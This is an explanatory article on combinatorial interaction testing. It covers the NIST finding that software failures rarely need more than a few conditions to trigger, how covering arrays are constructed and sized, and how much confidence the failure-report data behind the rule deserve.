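# Combinatorial interaction testing and how few conditions it takes to trigger a software fault

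## What interaction testing is and what the NIST finding claims

Combinatorial interaction testing is a method for choosing software tests. The tester lists what can vary between runs of a program, such as inputs, settings and the operating system, and builds a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for every pair of these at least once. Stricter versions do the same for every group of three, and so on up to about six. The method owes much of its present standing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose researchers began in 1999 to count how many conditions it takes to make real software fail. The failures they could classify usually took one or two conditions and never more than six. Testers use the method mostly on systems with many settings, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*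 (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes recent uses on machine-learning models as well.

Interaction testing is used because most programs have too many possible input combinations to test them all. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs, each of which can take 10 values. The device has 10²⁰ possible settings, and most real programs have even more. A machine running a million tests a second would need about three million years to test every setting of the device. Most budgets pay for only a few hundred tests, which would cover a few in every 10¹⁸ settings.

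Each thing the tester varies is called a parameter, and each setting it can take is a value. A parameter can be input data, such as the amount on an invoice, or part of the configuration, such as the browser. A test gives every parameter one value. A test oracle is the means of telling whether the resulting output is correct. It can be a mathematical model that computes the expected answer or, at its crudest, a check for whether the program crashed. Interaction testing is a form of black-box testing, which means that the tester uses only the program's inputs and outputs.

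### Faults that need two conditions

A fault is a defect in a program. A failure is the wrong behaviour that follows when something sets the fault off. A program can carry a fault for years without failing, because nobody has yet given it the inputs that lead to the defective lines. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, NIST's guide for working testers, illustrate this with a fragment much like the following:

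```
if (pressure < 10) {
    if (volume > 300) {
        // defective lines
    } else {
        // correct lines
    }
}
```

The program fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300 in the same run. A tester who tries low pressures only with ordinary volumes, and high volumes only with ordinary pressures, won't see the failure.

Real products have shipped with faults of this kind. Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, reviewed 15 years of US recalls of medical devices with software problems. One manufacturer reported that a ventilator could fail when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its total flow volume was less than 2.2 litres per minute. Neither setting looks alarming alone (0 metres is sea level). Other faults needed only one condition. For example, old electrodes caused one device to display an error message instead of raising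 an equipment alert. A pump fault needed four conditions at once, the most of any case: a patient had received a demand dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged.

In 2004 Kuhn and colleagues named this count the failure-triggering fault interaction (FTFI) number. It is the number of conditions that must hold together for a fault to cause a failure. The FTFI number is 1 for the electrodes, 2 for the ventilator and 4 for the pump. A condition may be a single value (altitude 0) or a range (flow below 2.2).

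The FTFI number measures how hard a failure is to trigger, and has little to do with how much damage the failure does or how complex the code is. The same authors point out that the Ariane 5 rocket was lost through a failure with an FTFI number of 1. Its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4, and a numerical conversion in the software could not handle the value. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field led to a division by zero, which brought down the local network and disabled the ship.

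Many of the possible tests will also trigger a failure with a low FTFI number. If a fault in the 20-input device needs two conditions, each of which matches one value in ten, then one combination in a hundred fails. That makes 10¹⁸ failing combinations, and the tester has to run only one of them. One test can also cover many pairs of values. A test that sets 20 inputs contains 190 pairs, and one commercial tool covered all 19,000 pairs of values for this device in 180 tests. A covering array of strength *t* is a table of tests in which every combination of values for any *t* parameters appears at least once. Testing with strength 2 is called pairwise testing.

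### From farm plots to compilers

*Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software* (Kuhn and Okun, 2006) traces the idea behind interaction testing to agricultural experiments of the 1920s, in which a researcher might want to compare six varieties of seed under five fertilisers on five types of soil. The statistician R. A. Fisher and his contemporaries worked out how to arrange such trials so that a manageable number of plots would still separate the effects of seed, fertiliser and soil. Their methods, known as design of experiments, later spread to clinical trials and manufacturing.

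One of their designs was the Latin square, a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column. If the rows are four crops, the columns four ways of applying a treatment, and the symbols four treatments, the grid calls for 16 plots instead of the 64 a full trial needs, and every crop is still tested with every treatment.

In *Orthogonal Latin Squares*, Mandl (1985) applied this to compilers, which translate source code into something a machine can run. Mandl wanted to check that compilers for the language Ada compared characters correctly when a programmer had defined an unusual alphabetical order. The tests varied four factors: the left character, the right character, the comparison operator, and whether the program wrote each character out or held it in a variable. Each factor had four possibilities, for 256 combinations in all. Mandl ran 16, chosen so that every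 pair of possibilities from two different factors occurred exactly once. The reasoning was that if 254 of the 256 tests had passed, nobody would worry much about the last two, so further tests must stop adding information at some point, but that leaves open where.

Others soon adapted the designs to software. *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) credits Keizo Tatsumi with two observations from 1987. A software test needs each combination only once, rather than equally often as in a farm trial. A test plan must also leave out combinations that cannot exist, such as a browser on an operating system that does not run it.

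Telephone companies then brought pairwise testing into industrial use. AT&T applied it to its StarMail system, and Bellcore, the research company of the regional telephone operators, built a test generator named AETG. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) illustrates the method with a telephone call that has four parameters of three values each, or 81 possible scenarios. Starting from a default call and changing one parameter at a time takes nine tests and covers 30 of the 54 pairs of values, while a pairwise plan covers all 54 in the same number of tests. The Bellcore group justified the approach by saying that in many systems the troublesome faults come from the interaction of a few parameters. This was a plausible practitioner's belief, but the group gave no count of how many faults need two conditions and how many need three or five.

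The count came out of the work on medical devices. In an interview, LogiGear Magazine's *D. Richard Kuhn*, Kuhn said that while he and Wallace were studying the recalls, Raghu Kacker of NIST's mathematics division showed him some work from Bell Labs on design of experiments and testing. Kuhn began to wonder what share of the recalled devices had failed through interactions, and how complicated those interactions were. He was surprised to find that nobody had looked. He was nearly right, since the review of earlier work by Kuhn and colleagues lists only one attempt from outside NIST to characterise such interactions, and it concerned two known faults on a single screen of a database program.

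After medical devices, NIST studied a web browser, a web server and a NASA data system. The 2010 guide summarizes the results as the interaction rule, which states that most failures come from one parameter or from two acting together, and progressively fewer come from three or more.

### The argument as a conditional

If no fault in a system needs more than *t* conditions, then testing all *t*-way combinations finds every fault that exhaustive testing would find. Each fault is triggered by some set of at most *t* conditions, each on one parameter, and a covering array of strength *t* has a row in which all of those conditions hold. When the tester runs that row, the program fails and the oracle detects the failure.

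NIST's researchers describe such testing as pseudo-exhaustive, a term Kuhn and Okun take from electronic circuit testing. An output of a circuit usually depends on only some of the inputs, so an engineer can divide the circuit into segments and test each one exhaustively. The engineer can tell from the wiring which inputs can reach which output, whereas the bound on *t* for software comes from a record of past failures in other programs.

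The conditional is nearly a tautology, so the important question is whether its premises hold, and several of them are easy to miss.

Interaction testing requires each parameter to have few values. Most real parameters have thousands or billions, so the tester divides the range into classes and tries one value from each, assuming that the program treats all values in a class alike. A tester who picked ventilator flow rates of 3, 5 and 10 litres per minute would have covered every pair in the table but missed the fault.

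Interaction testing works only when order and timing don't matter, because each row of a covering array describes a single set of conditions, not a sequence of events. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, for example, failed after a complex series of events deadlocked its critical processes, and a table of settings can't represent such a series. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, judged that the method would not work for most real-time software, which has to respond to events as they happen. The 2004 paper gives a slightly milder assessment, that the method would probably be less effective there. Researchers have since built covering arrays for sequences of events, but these are constructed differently and have their own list of things to cover.

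The input model, which is the tester's list of parameters, values and the constraints between them, must include every condition that could help trigger a fault. Kuhn and Reilly required that *t* be small and that a tester be able to list these conditions from the specification, and they thought the second requirement was the more problematic. For example, a tester of the pump who had not thought of elapsed time as a parameter could have covered all four-way combinations of the other parameters without ever waiting 31 days.

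Each test must also exercise the combinations it contains. Fögen and Lichter (2018), in *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of a web shop that rejects orders below 25 dollars. A test with a one-dollar order stops at the rejection, so its other pairs of values remain untested even though the table lists them as covered.

Interaction testing also requires an oracle, a way to determine what the program should do with each input. In their guide, Kuhn and colleagues call this the most glaring difficulty of all, since even a thousand generated inputs are of little use without one.

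The tester still needs a value for *t*, and the 2004 paper acknowledges that "we can never know in advance what degree of interaction is required". It proposes relying on experience instead. If a long history of failures in some class of application includes none that needed more than four conditions, then five-way testing is a reasonable goal for the next application of that class. This is sensible engineering advice, but it turns a deduction into an induction. How far to trust it depends on how complete the history is and how closely the new system resembles the old ones.

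### Three claims that are easy to run together

The interaction rule proper is that *most faults take only a few conditions to trigger*. It describes how frequently this happens in the software that people have examined, so individual exceptions don't refute it. The rule is enough to make interaction testing worth the money, because a method that finds most faults cheaply does not have to find all of them.

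NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a web page updated in 2025, states that the original studies found no failures involving more than six factors and that none have been found since. In the interview, Kuhn added of such failures, "This does not mean there aren't any". Adding five more `if` statements around the defective lines in the fragment above, each on a different parameter, would create a fault that needs seven conditions. So six cannot be a limit for programs in general. At most, it describes the programs that people tend to write and the failures that they tend to notice and report. Fögen and Lichter lose this distinction when they summarise the same studies as indicating that four- to six-way testing should trigger all failures of a system, which is a much stronger claim than that it would have triggered all the recorded failures.

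Covering six-way combinations does not remove the need to understand the software. Hardly anyone writes that it does, but the field's language can give that impression. Mandl advertised the "informational equivalent of exhaustive testing at a fraction of the cost". Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, put fault detection close to the exhaustive level, with test sets 20 to 700 times smaller. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* uses the phrase "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason" and warns that testing may not find every defect. SBA Research (2019), a Viennese research centre that works with the NIST group, tells students in its tutorial that the method is no silver bullet.

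Even if interaction testing were perfectly equivalent to exhaustive testing, it would cover only combinations of the parameters and values that somebody chose, and compare the outputs with what somebody believed to be correct. A black-box tester doesn't need to know the code, but does need to know the task and how such systems tend to fail in order to build the input model and the oracle before testing begins. Mandl relied on this knowledge for his 16 tests too. He tried each comparison operator, in each arrangement of character literals and variables, on only one pair of characters, because he thought it unlikely that a compiler would recognise two operands as equal when both had the value 17 but not when both had the value 18.

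## How covering arrays are built and how large they get

Once a tester has chosen the parameters and their values, building the covering array is a mathematical problem. The array has one row per test and one column per parameter. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2018) uses the standard notation CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*), where *N* is the number of tests, *t* the strength, *k* the number of parameters and *v* the number of values each parameter can take.

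The smallest useful case has three on-off switches, A, B and C. They have eight settings, and four tests cover every pair:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two switches take all four combinations of settings in the table: 00, 01, 10 and 11, where 0 means off and 1 means on. Three tests could not do this, because A and B alone have four combinations and each test contains only one of them. No test in the table has all three switches on, so these tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

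Each pair of values appears exactly once in this table, so it is also an orthogonal array. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) defines an orthogonal array as one where every combination appears equally often. Mandl's 16 compiler tests and the nine-test plan for the telephone call were both orthogonal. Software testing does not need this balance, as Tatsumi observed, and achieving it often takes extra tests. For example, four switches need five tests to cover every pair, so some pairs must repeat.

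The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of options. The NIST guide by Kuhn and colleagues gives the example of a word processor with ten on-off font options, such as bold and underline. The options can be set in 1,024 ways, but 13 tests cover every combination of settings for any three options.

### Counting the combinations

If each of *k* parameters has *v* values, there are C(*k*, *t*) ways to choose *t* parameters, and each choice has *v*ᵗ combinations of values. A covering array must therefore cover C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ combinations. Each test covers one combination for each choice of parameters, or C(*k*, *t*) in total, so the array needs at least *v*ᵗ tests. The font options have 120 groups of three and 960 combinations. Each test covers 120 of these, so at least 8 tests are needed. The actual table needs 13 because some combinations appear in more than one test.

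A short argument limits how far above the floor the best table can be. A test chosen at random contains a given combination with probability 1/*v*ᵗ. After *N* such tests, the expected number of combinations still missing is

C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ × (1 − 1/*v*ᵗ)ᴺ

Once *N* is large enough to push this below 1, at least one table of that size must have nothing missing. Solving for *N* gives roughly *v*ᵗ × ln(C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ), which Sarkar and Colbourn call the Stein–Lovász–Johnson bound. For fixed *t* and *v*, it grows only with the logarithm of *k*. Applying the formula to the device with 20 inputs of 10 values, and then changing one thing at a time, shows what is cheap and what is expensive:

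| Device | Combinations to cover | Floor | Size the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 inputs, 10 values, pairs | 19,000 | 100 | about 980 |
| 40 inputs instead of 20 | 78,000 | 100 | about 1,120 |
| 20 values instead of 10 | 76,000 | 400 | about 4,490 |
| Triples instead of pairs | 1.14 million | 1,000 | about 13,900 |
| 4-way instead of pairs | 48 million | 10,000 | about 177,000 |

Good generators produce arrays far smaller than the guaranteed size, and the device needs only about 180 tests to cover all pairs. A 4-way array that was as close to its lower bound would have 18,000 tests, so 20,000 is an optimistic estimate. Either number is too many for a team that checks results by hand.

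Doubling the number of inputs adds few tests because the existing tests can also set the new inputs. Mathematicians know the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of settings for on-off switches, and *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction that achieves it. With six tests, every switch is on in the first. Each switch is also on in exactly two of the other five, and no two switches have the same two tests. There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, so this works for ten switches. Any two switches are both on in the first test. Because their pairs of tests differ, each is on in some test where the other is off. Together they are on in at most four of the last five tests, so both are off in at least one. The number of available choices roughly doubles with each added test, and the same approach covers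 a thousand switches with 14 tests.

Most real systems mix parameters with few values and parameters with many. The floor is then the product of the *t* largest numbers of values. Kuhn and colleagues describe an application that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 platforms, the floor for pairs is 3 × 3 = 9, and their table has ten tests. Kuhn and Okun generated arrays for a module of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. It has 12 inputs, two of them with ten values and the rest with two to four:

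| Strength | Floor | Tests generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 405 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,375 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 4,220 |
| 6 | 7,200 | 10,902 |

The two ten-valued inputs account for most of these tests. If the tester could describe each of them with five values, every floor in the table would fall to a quarter of its current value. So the tester's choice of values can affect the number of tests more than the choice of algorithm does.

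### Two greedy methods

Finding the smallest covering array is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in all cases. Most tools therefore use a greedy algorithm, which at each step makes the choice that covers the most new combinations and never revises earlier choices.

AETG, the Bellcore tool, builds a covering array one test at a time. It keeps a record of the uncovered combinations, looks for a test that contains many of them, adds that test and updates the record. Even finding the best next test is NP-hard, so AETG uses a good one that may not be the best.

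The three switches show how the greedy rule can produce a larger table than necessary. If the first test is 000, it covers three of the 12 pairs. Both 011 and 111 would then cover three new pairs, so the rule allows either. If the second test is 011, adding 101 and 110 completes the table with four tests. If the second test is 111, six pairs are still missing and no remaining test covers more than two of them, so the final table has five tests.

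IPOG, the method in NIST's free tool ACTS, adds one parameter at a time. Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023), in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, outline the general strategy, and it is easy to run by hand on the switches:

1. Write out every combination of the first *t* parameters. For pairs these are A and B, with rows 00, 01, 10 and 11.
2. Add a column for C, and in each row choose the value that covers more new pairs. Row 00 is a tie, so take 0. Row 01 takes 1, because 0 would repeat the pair A = 0, C = 0. Row 10 takes 1, because 0 would repeat B = 0, C = 0. Row 11 takes 0, because 1 would repeat two pairs.
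3. If any pairs are still missing, add rows for them. Here none are, and the result is the table of four tests above.

A fourth switch, D, does need new rows. The greedy choices for D are 0 in the first row, 1 in the second, either value in the third, where they tie, and whichever value covers more new pairs in the fourth. Whichever way the tie is broken, two pairs remain that cannot share a test. If D is 0 in the third row, those pairs are B = 1 with D = 0 and B = 0 with D = 1. IPOG run this way therefore ends with six tests. Five are enough if D is 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the fourth, and 0011 is added as the fifth test. The greedy rule misses this solution because it sets D to 1 in the second row, which covers three new pairs, while 0 would cover only two.

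Building a covering array column by column takes less memory than building it row by row. A row-by-row generator keeps a record of every combination, and Sarkar and Colbourn calculate that 54 parameters with three values each have 18.8 billion 6-way combinations. A column-by-column generator tracks only the combinations that involve the newest parameter, at most about 2.1 billion in this case.

Both approaches are least efficient near the end. In *SeqTG*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran two widely used greedy tools, PICT and Jenny, on 100 randomly generated systems with 5 to 30 parameters. About 40% of the tests went to covering the last 10% of the pairs. By then the missing pairs are scattered and few of them fit into the same test. In a 6-way example with 16 parameters, Sarkar and Colbourn found that the first 1,000 rows of a careful algorithm covered about as much as 1,000 random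 rows, and the careful choices helped only later. They therefore generate the early rows at random, which takes almost no memory, and save the careful search for the remainder. For strengths 5 and 6 and roughly 20 to 60 parameters, this produced arrays smaller than the best then known, in some cases by more than half.

### Algebra, annealing and solvers

Algebra can produce some arrays without a search. For three-valued parameters, each choice of *a* and *b* from 0, 1 and 2 gives a test with four entries: *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, with each sum replaced by its remainder after division by 3. Any two entries determine *a* and *b*, so the nine tests cover every pair of values for any two of the four parameters exactly once. The same method works for any prime number of values. Tzanakis used more elaborate structures of this kind to find 37 arrays of strength 4 and one of strength 5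 that improved on the best known sizes. However, most direct constructions stop at strength 3, and their regularity is hard to keep when parameters have different numbers of values or some combinations are impossible.

Simulated annealing starts with a table that has gaps in its coverage and changes entries at random. It keeps the changes that close gaps and, early on, some that open new ones, so that the search does not get stuck. Sarkar and Colbourn credit this and similar searches with many of the smallest known arrays, but the searches take too much time and memory on many problems of practical size.

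Solver-based methods write the task as equations and inequalities over whole numbers, which a general optimisation program then solves. Yang and colleagues found that describing the whole table this way becomes infeasible beyond about 20 parameters. Their tool lets a greedy generator cover the easy pairs, then uses the solver to choose each remaining test and to discard tests that have become redundant. On 200 large problems, it ranked first for compactness in 94% of those without constraints and 99% of those with heavy constraints. Compactness matters most to teams that rerun the same tests after every code change, because they run each superfluous test many times.

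### Constraints and masked faults

All of this assumes that any value can be combined with any other, which isn't true of every system. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) give the example of a shopping app with four parameters: the total price, a domestic or international address, the delivery speed and the payment method. The app doesn't offer same-day delivery abroad, and it accepts gift cards only for domestic same-day orders.

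A pairwise array built without these rules has 13 tests, four of which are invalid orders. One is a $500 international order with same-day delivery, paid through PayPal. If the app rejects it because of the delivery rule, the payment code never runs. This is also the only test in the table that combines $500 with PayPal. If the app mishandles such payments, the tester can run all 13 tests without finding the fault, because the invalid pair masks it. Deleting the four invalid tests does not help, because that also removes the only test of a $500 PayPal payment.

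The generator has to apply the constraints from the start, so that every test is valid and every valid pair appears in at least one test. For the shopping app, Jin and colleagues give such an array with 12 tests. The generator must also work out what the rules imply. Neither of the app's two rules directly forbids combining gift cards with two-day delivery, but together they rule it out. A generator that did not detect this would keep searching for a test that does not exist. Testers still need to check error handling, which they can do in separate tests with one invalid combination each, so that one refusal does not hide another.

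Constraints can raise or lower the minimum number of tests. Serra and colleagues consider the three switches with a rule that no two may be off together. Three tests (011, 101 and 110) are then enough, instead of four. Adding a fourth switch that no rule affects raises the minimum to six, one more than without the rule, because each of the first three switches must be off once with the new switch on and once with it off, and no two of them can be off in the same test. In random problems with 10 to 50 switches, one to ten forbidden pairs generally raised the minimum, while 20 or more could raise or lower it.

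Serra and colleagues also show that constraints make the search harder. The construction described earlier gives a minimal pairwise array for any number of unconstrained switches, but finding one is NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden. Their exact algorithm often reached its 30-minute limit. Their faster heuristic solved more than twice as many problems and matched the minimum whenever the exact algorithm found it. When the heuristic finished, none of the older methods they tried, including ACTS, AETG and simulated annealing, had found a smaller array.

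For years, new generators could only be compared with older ones, so nobody could tell how much smaller their arrays could get. In *How Low Can We Go?*, Krupke, Perk and colleagues (2025) look for a large set of combinations of which no two fit into the same valid test. Each combination in the set needs its own test, so the size of the set is a lower bound on the number of tests. An array with exactly that many tests is provably minimal. They found provably minimal arrays for 63% of 47 small and medium-sized configurable systems, including one with 1,179 options. On 60% of the systems, they improved on the array sizes from earlier methods by at least 20%.

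### Where generation breaks down

The Linux kernel has well over 10,000 configuration options, many of which depend on others. Ten thousand on/off options would have about 200 million pairs of values, which a computer can list easily, and 1.3 trillion triples. Recording whether each triple has appeared yet would take about 170 gigabytes at one bit per triple, and a greedy generator constantly reads and updates that record.

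Without constraints, the bound above guarantees that a 3-way array for 10,000 switches needs at most about 210 tests. The constraints are a greater obstacle than the array's size. A particular triple may be possible only when dozens of other options have particular settings, so a random valid configuration will seldom contain it. The generator may have to call a logic solver to find out whether the triple is possible at all. Krupke and colleagues report that neither of the two kinds of solver they used scales well enough alone, even for pairs in much smaller systems. They instead repeatedly delete part of a test set and solve for the best replacement. For a system like the kernel, a tester can therefore run out of computing power while generating the tests, well before running them becomes a problem.

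### Mixed strength, event order and finding the culprit

Testers can reduce the number of tests by using high strength only where it matters. *MulTi-Wise Sampling* (2024) covers different groups of options at different strengths and evaluates the idea on four real systems. By the counting argument, this should save far more tests when the inputs left out of the high-strength group have many values than when they have few. In the TCAS module, full 4-way coverage needs at least 1,200 tests because two of the inputs have ten values each. If the tester wants 4-way coverage only among the other ten inputs, and pairwise coverage everywhere else, the lower bound drops to 100.

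Sequence covering arrays, to which Kuhn and colleagues devote a chapter of their guide, test the order of events. Each test is an ordering of all the events, and every possible order of any *t* events must occur in some test, though other events may come in between. Two tests are always enough for pairs, because any ordering and its reverse cover both orders of every pair. Triples need at least six tests, since three events have six orders. The argument from random tests also applies here, and it shows that 37 of the 3,628,800 orderings of ten events can be chosen to cover all orders of any three. Sequence covering arrays can help expose some faults like Mars Pathfinder's, but a plain array includes each event only once per test and does not vary the time between events. Constraints apply here too, because a program can't close a file before opening it.

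A covering array can show that a fault exists but often doesn't identify which values trigger it. Suppose only test 4 of the three-switch table fails, the one with A and B on and C off. None of its three pairs of values appears in any other test, so any of them could be the cause. The tester can usually find out which by rerunning the test with one switch changed. If it still fails with C on, for example, C is irrelevant and the cause is the pair A and B.

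Such follow-up is harder when the system behaves differently from run to run. A locating array avoids the follow-up because each combination appears in a different set of tests, so the set of tests that fail identifies the faulty combination. This takes more tests. For the shopping app without its rules, Jin and colleagues need 13 tests to cover all pairs and 19 to locate a single faulty pair.

Locating arrays can mislead when there are more faults than the tester assumed, because two faulty pairs may together cause the same failures that a third pair would cause if it alone were faulty. A detecting array prevents this mistake, and takes 24 tests for the app. It ensures that if one pair is faulty, every other pair appears in at least one test without it. The tester can then rule out every pair that appears in a passing test, which leaves only the faulty one. If two pairs are faulty, the tester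 may be unable to rule out some pairs that are not, but will never rule out a faulty pair, because every test that contains it fails.

Designing arrays that locate two faults at once is much harder. In an example from Dougherty and colleagues, 20 parameters with three values each have 1,710 pairs of values. Two of those pairs can be faulty in about 1.5 million ways, and checking that each would produce a different pattern of test failures takes more than a trillion comparisons. Constraints can also make two causes impossible to separate with any number of tests. In the shopping app, every gift-card order is both domestic and same-day, so no set of valid orders can show whether gift cards fail with domestic addresses or with same-day delivery.

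## What failure reports show

A tester choosing a strength needs to know how many conditions it took to make similar software fail. Bug databases have no field for this number. People who file reports describe what they did and what went wrong, so somebody has to read each report and work out which details mattered. NIST's researchers did this first, and other groups have done it since.

### The counts

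Kuhn and colleagues note that only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical device study contained enough information to tell how many conditions triggered the failure. Of those failures, 106 needed one or two conditions, two needed three, and the pump fault needed four.

Kuhn and Reilly then studied the public bug databases of two open-source programs, both early releases still in development. They read all 194 reports for the Mozilla browser with the status "Verified, Fixed, Critical". They also read 171 reports for the Apache web server, taken from an old bug database because its replacement did not yet contain enough reports.

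For the NASA study, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo read 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a system that gathers raw scientific data, analyses it and stores the results. Each report had text fields for how the fault was found and resolved.

The network security data came from outside NIST. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn credits them to K. Z. Bell's 2006 dissertation at North Carolina State University. Bell's earlier work with Vouk drew on a public database of security flaws.

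Three later data sets use roughly the same unit. *How do bugs surface?* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2016) classified 666 bug reports from Apache and the MySQL database by the conditions that exposed each failure. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) counted the factors in 242 reports of MySQL failures. The percentages below for these two sets come from *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn), as reprinted by Fögen and Lichter.

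Fögen and Lichter also counted the conditions needed to trigger failures in a life insurance system with 2.5 million lines of code. Its issue tracker held 434 failure reports. They set aside eight that had too little information and 38 that depended on timing or on the order of actions. Another 176 described failures that occurred with any input, because the software copied values wrongly between systems. Of the remaining 212 failures, 162 needed one condition, 40 needed two, six needed three and four needed four.

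Each figure in the table is the percentage of failures that needed at most that many conditions:

| Data set | Failures counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mozilla browser | about 180 | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Apache server | 84 or 168 | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 329 | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
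| Network security (Bell) | – | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Apache and MySQL (Cotroneo and colleagues) | up to 666 | 9 | 47 | 75 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| MySQL (Kacker and colleagues) | 242 | 49 | 86 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Life insurance system | 212 | 76 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The table has fewer Mozilla and Apache failures than the 194 and 171 reports Kuhn and Reilly had, because their percentages do not fit those totals. One Mozilla report in 194 would be 0.5%, but their smallest figure is 0.6%. The Mozilla figures fit 180 reports, of which 137 needed at most two conditions, 171 at most three, 175 at most four and 179 at most five. Those 137 split into 51.5 reports with one condition and 85.5 with two, so Kuhn and Reilly may have divided one doubtful report between the two groups. The Apache figures fit 84 reports exactly, with 35, 24, 16, 6, 0 and 3 in the six groups. They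 also fit 168, but only if every count is even.

Kuhn and Reilly say they could not classify some reports in each database, but they don't say how many. These figures imply 14 for Mozilla and either three or 87 for Apache. If it was 87, the Apache percentages describe only half the sample. There is also little evidence for the number six. One Mozilla report and three Apache reports (or six, if 168 were classified) needed six conditions, and no other data set in the table goes above five.

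### Where the studies disagree

The share of failures that needed only one condition ranges from 9% to 76%. Part of this range probably comes from how researchers chose and counted the failures, because different studies of the same programs found very different shares. Kuhn and Reilly found that 42% of Apache failures needed one condition, and Kacker and colleagues found 49% for MySQL. Cotroneo and colleagues found only 9% in a mixture of failures from the two programs, although a mixture should fall between the two figures. They considered a program's environment as well as its workload, which would tend to raise the number of conditions counted per failure. They may also have sampled harder bugs.

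Pairwise testing could have missed from 3% to 53% of these failures, depending on the data set. The studies agree much more closely about four conditions, which were enough for 96% to 100% of failures in every set. They therefore support four-way testing more firmly than they support any estimate of what pairwise testing would find. In the data from Cotroneo and colleagues, fewer than half of the failures needed only one or two conditions, so the interaction rule as NIST usually words it does not hold there.

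Kuhn and Reilly suggested that browser and server failures might need more conditions than medical device failures because the programs are larger and more complex. The later evidence doesn't fit a simple effect of size. The insurance system is more than ten times as large as the Mozilla release they studied, yet 76% of its countable failures needed only one condition, compared with 29% for Mozilla.

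Faults in products already in use are also not consistently harder or easier to trigger than faults in software still in development. Kuhn and colleagues had expected them to be harder, but faults in the medical devices are among the easiest in the table to trigger, while those in Bell's network software, which was also in use, are among the hardest.

NIST also has a much larger data set of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable, from the US National Vulnerability Database. The guide by Kuhn and colleagues keeps this set separate because it covers only one kind of failure. One condition was enough to trigger 93% of the vulnerabilities, two were enough for 99%, and three for practically all. Bell's data also concern security flaws, but one condition was enough for only 17% of them. So even a sample of thousands gives a poor estimate of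 how many conditions trigger other kinds of failure, including other security failures.

### Counting the conditions in a report

Kuhn and Reilly illustrate their method with Mozilla bug 106763, whose description reads "Subscribe window is blank until you enter a search term". They counted one condition, the user opening the subscribe window.

A detail counts as a condition if the failure would not occur without it. By that standard, the Mozilla bug arguably has two conditions, because the window is blank only while the search box is empty. NIST counted a similar condition in the pump fault, that nobody had changed the clock. But if the search box always starts out empty, any test that opens the window will reveal the bug, so a tester could reasonably count only one condition. The right count therefore depends partly on what a test does by default.

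The number of conditions counted for a fault depends partly on what the reader of a failure report treats as a parameter. In *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, Kuhn, Simos and Kacker describe a find-and-replace function that writes past the end of its memory when the search string and the replacement string are both one character long. They count two conditions, one on the length of each string. This count is useful to a tester only if the input model includes string length.

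Kuhn and Reilly found that almost every condition in the reports for the Mozilla browser was unique to one report, whereas the same condition often appeared in several Apache reports. A tester could therefore learn from old Apache reports which settings to vary, but old Mozilla reports would give much less help with the next bug, even though 95% of Mozilla's failures needed at most three conditions. None of these studies ran a covering array on the software, so the percentages show what testing could find if the tester had already listed the right conditions.

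### Errors in both directions

Some counts are probably too high. People who reported Apache bugs often listed their configuration settings, and Kuhn and Reilly could not always tell which ones mattered. A report might list six settings when only two were needed to trigger the failure. Kuhn and colleagues explain in their 2004 paper that they made conservative assumptions in such cases, and that some failures with high counts may have needed fewer conditions. This matters most for the maximum of six, since most of the reports behind it came from Apache.

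Other counts are probably too low. Many Mozilla reports named the function that triggered the bug, and Kuhn and Reilly counted a call to that function as one condition. But the function might itself set several conditions that together caused the failure. There could also be several ways to call it, each requiring different user inputs. A tester who can't call the function directly has to find a combination of inputs that leads to the call.

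Reports can also leave conditions out. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) examined bug reports for the programming environment Eclipse, the office suite OpenOffice and the web application Nuxeo. The study notes that missing details about the application or its environment may have lowered the number of faults it attributed to the huge number of possible combinations. People who report bugs often don't know which details of their system are unusual, so a reader can't correct for these omissions from the text alone.

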